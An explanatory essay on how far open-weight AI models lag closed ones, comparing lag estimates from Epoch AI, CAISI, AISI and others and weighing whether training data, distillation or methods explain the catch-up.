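# Whether data explains how quickly open-weight AI models catch up with closed ones

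## Open-weight models and what goes into training them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's products or an API, a paid interface that lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. Most of the leading open-weight models come from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, which makes GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the closed models at the frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date.

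The same company can release the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Alibaba kept its large Qwen3-Max behind an API. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API in November 2026 and only promised to release the weights later (Willison (2026)).

Open-weight developers have far less computing power than their closed rivals. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Yet the open-weight developers' lag has averaged only about four months since January 2026. Epoch measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score on the Epoch Capabilities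 Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. In Epoch AI's model table, GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative because OpenAI does not publish a figure, but it would have to be far too high for the two models to have used similar amounts of computation. Something other than raw computation let Moonshot nearly match GPT-5.

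### Compute, data and methods

What a developer puts into a model falls under three headings: training compute, data and training methods.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Most large models now have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so only those are included in the calculation. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate excludes the experiments that lead up to the final training run. At MiniMax and Zhipu, those experiments cost much more than the final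 runs.

Compute and data are not fully separate inputs under the rule of thumb, because doubling the number of tokens also doubles the compute. So when people argue that better data drives progress, they mostly mean what the data contains and how clean it is, and only partly how much there is.

Few developers describe that content in detail. *Motif 3* (2026) is an exception. It reports that a model with a Korean emphasis was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70% of the corpus came from collections that the chipmaker NVIDIA had already published, with separate sets for web text, code, mathematics and law. More often, developers release the weights but keep the data private. The developers behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), who published the full process of making six models, remark that the data and decisions behind open-weight models are rarely disclosed. This makes it much harder to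 tell whether data or methods explain the catch-up, because information about the data is missing for most of the models in question.

Training methods cover everything else, including the architecture (how the model's parts connect), the optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters), the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses beforehand) and much practical know-how. DeepSeek publishes much of this. It trained V4-Pro in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, with a peak learning rate (which controls the size of each change to the parameters) of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. When sudden jumps in the model's error threatened the training run, its engineers found that they could stabilise training by using a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose the active experts. They admit they do not fully understand why this works.

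The optimiser Muon is a clear example of a gain from methods alone. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that in its earlier experiments Muon substantially outperformed AdamW, the usual choice, at the same compute and model size, and therefore on the same amount of data. Only the rule for updating parameters differed. Such clean comparisons are rare, and the line between methods and data is sometimes blurred. A program that filters junk out of web pages is an algorithm, but it improves the data, and Epoch counts filtering and mixing as data improvements.

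### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage takes a different kind of data.

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict text. Given "Water boils at 100 degrees", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters so that "Celsius" becomes more likely. The data includes web pages, books, code and papers. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 on about twice as many. Moonshot also added synthetic data, which is produced by a model, to Kimi K2's training data to get more out of a limited stock of high-quality text (*Kimi K2*).

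A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that uses tools. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses. For example, a prompt might contain a Python loop that never ends and a question about what is wrong with it, and the response would identify the fault and correct it. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now it predicts the tokens of the response. These datasets are small compared with those used for pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that its fine-tuning dataset held 20 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

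The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model trains on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check. For example, the task might be to fix a software bug that causes a set of tests to fail. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass the tests, the training algorithm makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. For mathematics, the program can simply compare the final answer with the correct one. For work that no program can check, such as an open-ended report, DeepSeek has the model itself grade attempts against a written rubric.

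At this stage, the developer supplies a task, a checker and a simulated computer, which together make up an "environment", and the model writes the rest of the data. An outsider's answers cannot replace the model's own attempts, because the method depends on the model learning from what it does itself. But companies buy and sell environments. Lambert reported in Interconnects in April 2026 that the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new ones, and that followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. So data may well explain the catch-up, but a closed model's API need not be the only source of that data.

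### Efficiency gains and "algorithmic progress"

Researchers compare these different kinds of improvement by converting them all into compute. An improvement's compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. Suppose a developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP last year to reach a certain score, and needs only 2 × 10²⁴ this year with a better recipe. The gain is a factor of five. If the developer uses the full 10²⁵ FLOP with the new recipe, it should get a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 5 × 10²⁵. Forecasters call this larger number "effective compute".

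Software progress is the yearly gain from better data and better methods together. Outsiders estimate it using models whose training compute, release date and benchmark scores they know or can guess. They calculate how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score has fallen. An Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and describes the underlying evidence as pretty shoddy.

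For years forecasters called this quantity "algorithmic progress", because they had a measure of compute and needed a name for whatever compute did not explain. But their datasets do not record the quality of training data, so improvements in data are counted as algorithmic progress along with new optimisers and architectures. The Epoch essay, whose author had also used the term, now calls it something of a misnomer. It points out that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a model from almost six years earlier, and that the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain that gain.

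Developers' own figures also don't separate the effect of data from that of other changes. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's July 2026 model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, so it should need about 40% of the compute for the same result. It attributes the gain to two architectural changes, a new mixture-of-experts framework, and "refined training and data recipes". Moonshot is in a position to know how much each contributed, but it reports only the combined gain. DeepSeek likewise credits architecture, data quality and training together when explaining why its small V4-Flash base model beats a much larger predecessor on most tests.

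Learning from a larger model also makes training look more efficient than it was. Researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with the help of a larger one called BERT, and it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the usual accounting counts the small model's compute and ignores the compute that went into BERT. On the same accounting, a company that learns from a rival's model will seem remarkably efficient, whatever the quality of its own methods.

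### Two meanings of distillation

Learning from another model is called distillation, a term whose meaning has changed. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the older, strict sense in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In that sense, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns, not just the teacher's final answer.

An ordinary label for a photograph of a dog contains only the word "dog". In an example from *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), the teacher gives dog a probability of 0.9, cat 0.1, cow one in a million and car one in a billion. The student therefore also learns that this dog looks somewhat like a cat and hardly at all like a car. Hinton and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps a speech recogniser. Trained on the full dataset,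 it classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. Trained on only 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with the teacher's probabilities.

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text, and vocabularies now contain more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek uses strict distillation to finish training V4. It first trains more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. A single student model then generates its own answers, and at each position DeepSeek's software compares the student's full set of probabilities with that of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek can make this comparison because it owns the specialists. Training minimises the weighted sum over specialists of D_KL(student ‖ specialist), where D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

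A customer of another company's API cannot do this. Under the specification of OpenAI's API, *Create chat completion*, a customer may request probabilities for at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. Even those have been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models, according to documentation from Microsoft, which resells them. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* did get some probabilities from newer models with reasoning switched off, though many of their requests for more than one alternative per position failed. Lambert writes that the technical form of distillation "is not actually possible" through an API. That is perhaps slightly too strong for models that return 20 probabilities, since the few likeliest tokens usually account for most of the total probability. It does hold for reasoning models with reasoning switched on, which are the models a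 follower most wants to learn from.

Distillation now means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, as if people had written them. The answers contain the tokens the stronger model produced but not how likely the alternatives were. Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data", and Epoch also considers "distillation" inaccurate here, but the word remains in common use. The amount of text required is not enormous. Epoch estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025, takes around 4 billion tokens.

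### What depends on the answer

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI has improved mainly through more and better data. If so, data may also let followers catch up. Others credit training methods or computing power. The cause matters partly because it affects how long a lead lasts. Closed developers can monitor their customers and block misuse, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before such abilities become available to everyone.

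If closed developers restricted their APIs or kept their best models for selected customers, followers who depend on a stronger model's answers would fall further behind. Either change would have little effect on followers who get their methods from published papers and newly hired staff, or whose position depends mostly on how many chips they can obtain.

Forecasts of overall AI progress also depend on the answer. Epoch finds that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. If better data accounts for most of the past gains, a shortage of good text or useful training tasks would slow both closed and open-weight developers, however many chips they bought. Such a shortage would matter less if the gains came mainly from better methods.

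## How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. The spread matters for explaining the catch-up because a developer ten months behind has had much longer to copy published methods, hire experienced staff or buy older training tasks than one two months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from choices about what to count.

Some estimates rest on a composite index. Epoch AI uses its own, the ECI. In July, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) applied the ECI to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The most recent figure, from December, comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

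Other evaluators compared benchmarks one at a time or ran their own tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tracked 17 benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and followed with its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each new phase of AI development.

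Two more estimates cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. They come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October 2026.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
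| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?*, spring 2026 | 17 benchmarks, one at a time | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, own tests in five areas | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, own tests in four areas | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
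| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 months, or 6.1 by trend line |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first closed model of an era | 8.5 months from 2024, 4.8 from 2025 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

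### How Epoch arrives at four months

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open-weight one. The lag is the number of days since that date.

Averaging matters because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Measuring it on release day therefore gives its lowest value. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, according to Raschka, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

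ECI scores are uncertain, and Epoch accounts for this with a method called the bootstrap. Its software repeatedly draws a random sample from all the benchmark results, in which some results appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score from each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, because meeting it shows only that the closed model is no longer demonstrably better. A neutral rule would require the open-weight model to score higher about half the time. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

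The size of the gap in points also suggests that four months is too low. Over the same period, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by an average of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), three months more than the measured lag. Dropping the rule about ties raises the measured lag to six months, which accounts for two of those three months. The remaining month could come from the uneven timing of releases.

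On 23 April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4 in Epoch's table. The best open-weight model on that date, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.6, a gap of 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at the trend rate. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released 156 days before that date, so the strict rule gives a lag of 5.1 months. But Kimi K2.6 trails Gemini 3 Pro by only 1.9 points and the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, by 2.6, while the confidence interval around each score is about ten points wide. Under the 5% rule both would probably count as ties. The lag would then be counted from 5 February 2026 at the earliest, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), and would be two and a half months at most.

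The lag on the same day rises to eight and a half months if it is measured from the release of Kimi K2.6's nearest closed equivalent. That model is GPT-5, the closest leader below it, which scored 150.0. Measuring from when a closed model first pulled ahead of Kimi K2.6 gives five months. Closed models arrive in steps, and as the blogger scaling01 points out, using the next model up or the next one down will under- or overestimate the lag. scaling01 prefers to fit one trend line to open models and another to closed models, then measure the distance between them. For Kimi K3, with an estimated ECI of 155.5, the neighbouring closed models give lags of 4.4 and 5.3 months, and the trend lines give 6.1.

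This accounts for part of the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight. CAISI measures the lag from the release of the closed model with the most similar performance, which for DeepSeek V4 Pro is GPT-5.

### Public and private tests

The rest of that distance comes mostly from which tests the evaluators use. *How far behind are open models?* sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The overall result is based on about 110 such intervals. In spring 2026, the lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months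 on eight private ones.

This way of counting produces longer lags than a release-day comparison. An open-weight model that passes several thresholds at once closes old gaps along with recent ones, and all of them go into the average. This is why Kimi K2.5 has one ten-month interval, although the model as a whole was less far behind. But the method is the same for both sets of benchmarks, so it can't explain why the lag is nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks as on the public ones.

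CAISI found a similar split within a single model. V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, by DeepSeek's own figures, but it was closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θᵢ solves a task of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to give each model one ability score, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On any given task, Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4 Pro's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times.

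V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each of three public mathematics contests, ahead of Opus 4.6, which scored between 92% and 95%. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the non-public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

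The same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, while Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%, and was significantly behind even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That lag is shorter than V4 Pro's eight months, but the two are not strictly comparable because CAISI's July results include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

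Epoch AI thinks open-weight models do better on public tests plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively towards public benchmarks. This need not involve cheating. As Cloutier and colleagues note, a developer can build reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks and train on those. Test questions can also slip into the training data when a developer's filters miss them. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, saw signs of such tuning in Kimi K3, whose scores looked exceptional but whose behaviour seemed brittle. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but some independent results are consistent with this assessment. scaling01 reports that in early tests by Epoch, Kimi K3 did worse on the difficult FrontierMath problems than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow IKEA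 furniture assembly from photographs, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

Developers also choose which public results to advertise. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, 24 covered vision or agentic work and none covered cyber skills or very long documents. The measured lag also depends on the choice of index. Kimi K3 lagged by about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives agentic and short coding tasks 58% of the weight, and by more than five months on the ECI. These figures are for only one model in one week.

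Some flaws in private testing exaggerate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and those companies sometimes serve a slightly broken version of the model. Closed developers may also have seen some of the "private" questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges all of these problems. Hosting can't be the main explanation, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented servers, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months. Small differences in set-up can still affect results, and GLM-5.2's math scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out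 a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Open-weight models' shorter lag on public benchmarks than on private ones suggests that some of the catch-up comes from training data that resembles the public tests. Such data would help mainly on those tests, while a better optimiser or architecture should help about equally on both kinds. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets of benchmarks also differ in subject. For instance, all the benchmarks that the LessWrong analysis classes as "reasoning" are private, so the effect of keeping a test private is hard to separate from the effect of its subject.

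### Looking forward instead of back

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will need to match today's best closed model. It is often more useful, but nobody can measure it until they catch up.

The two lags can differ. If the leader improves faster than the follower, the follower reaches each new level after a longer delay than the last. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot's by about 14. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was only five or six months, but scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected Chinese models to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. The trend line for Moonshot alone reached that level in late December 2026.

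Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have beaten both dates. When its weights came out in November, it scored 337 on the Progress Index that Raschka uses, above Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Fable 5 is a close relative of Mythos Preview and has almost the same ECI. So on this index, an open-weight model passed Fable 5 within five months of its release and reached the level of Mythos Preview about seven months after that model came out. The ECI could well give a later date, because Kimi K3 did much better on the other Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI.

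No open-weight model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest closed models available in December 2026, so the lag behind those two is still unknown. Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its release did not change the backward-looking lag, which is still measured from the day in September when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level. If a closed developer makes a large jump, this usual measure will not show it for months. The three-month lag is also specific to Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, is about six months behind. It scores 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

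### Models that closed developers hold back

Public comparisons date a model from its release, but closed developers often finish their models long before then. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the public release of Fable 5. In between, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

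Counting from the end of training would therefore date closed models months earlier. Open-weight developers also have delays, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag. scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing in the US adds about a month. Long delays also aren't new, as GPT-4 shows, so they affect the size of the lag more than whether it grows or shrinks over time.

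The right starting point for measuring the lag depends on the explanation being tested. If the explanation is that followers use a closed model's answers, the lag should be measured from its public release, because followers can't collect answers before customers have access. Ideas about training can spread earlier, for instance when an employee changes jobs.

### Cyber skills

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

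AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack unaided. The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Clark takes the longer lag on these attacks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, because it has few ranges and a model that stalls may either lack a particular hacking skill or lose track during a long task.

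The American tests agree with the lower end of that range. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, compared with six months overall.

By October the estimated lag was somewhat longer. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can build a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used it to show that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. After a jump like that, open-weight models improving at their usual speed take longer to reach the new level, and their lag grows until they do.

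In July AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump, but they did so fairly quickly. In September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

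### Whether the gap is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest claim that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and use different benchmarks for each, because a test that separates the best models in one year is too easy two years later. In each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model.

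In the first era, no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on the tests until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That took about 17 months, counting from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the second era, o1-preview came out in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The lag roughly halved from each era to the next.

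Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and these three depend on which closed models are chosen as targets. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the lag falls from 8.5 months to six, a much smaller improvement than with Opus 4.5. In the first era, the lag was 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after about seven. The lag in the second era depends on how catching up is defined. By Raschka's measure, the original DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind, because the Progress Index places it level with o1-preview. It scored 12 points lower than o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, so they count until the update in May.

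*How far behind are open models?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when the first DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets have no benchmark in common, which makes the result more credible. The trend after July 2024 is almost the same when the analysis is restricted to Chinese models. But some of the older scores come from the developers themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 initially judged which intervals to include, with people overruling it in some cases.

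Epoch AI's two estimates don't settle the matter. Its October 2025 study found an average lag of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding) and a gap of 7 points, while the newer study found four months and 8 points. The older study averaged over score levels instead of days, and its 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes the newer figure. The gap also varied widely over time. For part of summer 2024 there was no measurable gap, because Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

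Much of the conflict between estimates disappears when they start from the same date. Estimates that reach back to 2023 usually show a shrinking gap, because early open-weight models took so long to catch up. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match the original GPT-4, even under Epoch's generous rule. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months and found that it had narrowed over two years. Since DeepSeek-R1, the lag in general ability has not narrowed in this way. On Raschka's index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but on the private benchmarks it grew. On cyber skills, the lag fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months by the middle of 2026, and then stopped falling.

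Government testers in two countries, a research organisation and several independent analysts have all found that open-weight models catch up within months, using different tests and different rules. This finding is about as well established as anything in the field. The four-month estimate is near the low end because it counts statistical ties as catching up and relies largely on public benchmarks. Six to eight months is a better estimate for general ability in 2026. The lag has stayed roughly level since early 2025, and any explanation of the catch-up has to account for both its length and its stability.

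## The argument that data explains the catch-up

Patel's June 2026 essay, since retitled *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is mainly about how much more data AI models need than people do. Open-weight models get one paragraph. In it, Patel takes Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag and asks why catching up is so easy. Spelled out step by step, the argument is this:

1. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months.
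2. A follower catches up only by acquiring whatever drives AI progress.
3. A follower can take data from a closed model's public API, by collecting the model's answers and training on them.
4. A follower cannot take hyperparameters, training tricks or architectural refinements from an API.
5. If those methods drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.
6. So data is the main driver of progress.

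Patel doesn't state the second premise, but the conclusion needs it. The fourth is the least controversial, since customers can learn almost nothing from a model's output about the learning rate or batch size used to train it.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, takes the same view further and argues that no developer with an API can stay ahead for long, because competitors can generate training data with its best model. In one of its examples, OpenAI spent a lot of time and money on human annotators to make ChatGPT converse well, and other developers then trained on collections of ChatGPT's chats. Unlike Patel's paragraph, the essay also predicts that developers will keep their edge with models that they never let outsiders use.

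### Why models need so much data

Patel's paragraph draws on a wider view about sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. If training methods had improved greatly, models should now learn much more from the same data. Patel sees little sign of that in the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data instead.

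Larger models would not remove the need for data either. Patel's evidence is the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would remove only the term A/N^α. With the published values (α about 0.34, β about 0.28), a developer who began with the most efficient mix of size and data could then reach the same error with (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. That saving is tiny next to the gap between how much data models and people need, so a rich developer can't make up for a lack of data by using bigger models.

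A developer can, however, use computing power to make data. Patel sees reinforcement learning as a way of doing this. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, then trains on the correct ones much as it trained on text from the web. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing a success. If worked examples from experts raise the success rate to one in 100, the batch is almost certain to contain at least one.

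This description leaves out failed attempts. Models also learn from these in most reinforcement learning, so the process involves more than collecting good text and imitating it. But the description does explain why developers want so many human examples before reinforcement learning starts.

Patel suggests reading the job listings of Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce training data. The companies seek Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write up market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and grading rubrics and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. In *What are we scaling?* (2025), Patel had already described a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments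 to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the importance of this spending in an August 2026 interview with Patel. Greenblatt's main objection is that developers spend much more on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If each company's spending on expert-made examples stayed at about $100 million a year, Greenblatt expects that AI progress would be less than 25% slower. Models have also become good at mathematics and cyber work, although Anthropic, for one, doesn't seem to hire large numbers of experts in those fields to label data.

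That last point is about how far skills transfer. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a critical review of the interview, summarises Patel's view as being that AI learns a skill if and only if developers have plenty of checkable examples of it, though models can then combine such skills. The review rejects this even for current models. The "only if" does look too strong. Beren Millidge, who also thinks that data drives most progress, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. But data could still be the main driver of how quickly open-weight models catch up, even if each example teaches a model more than one skill.

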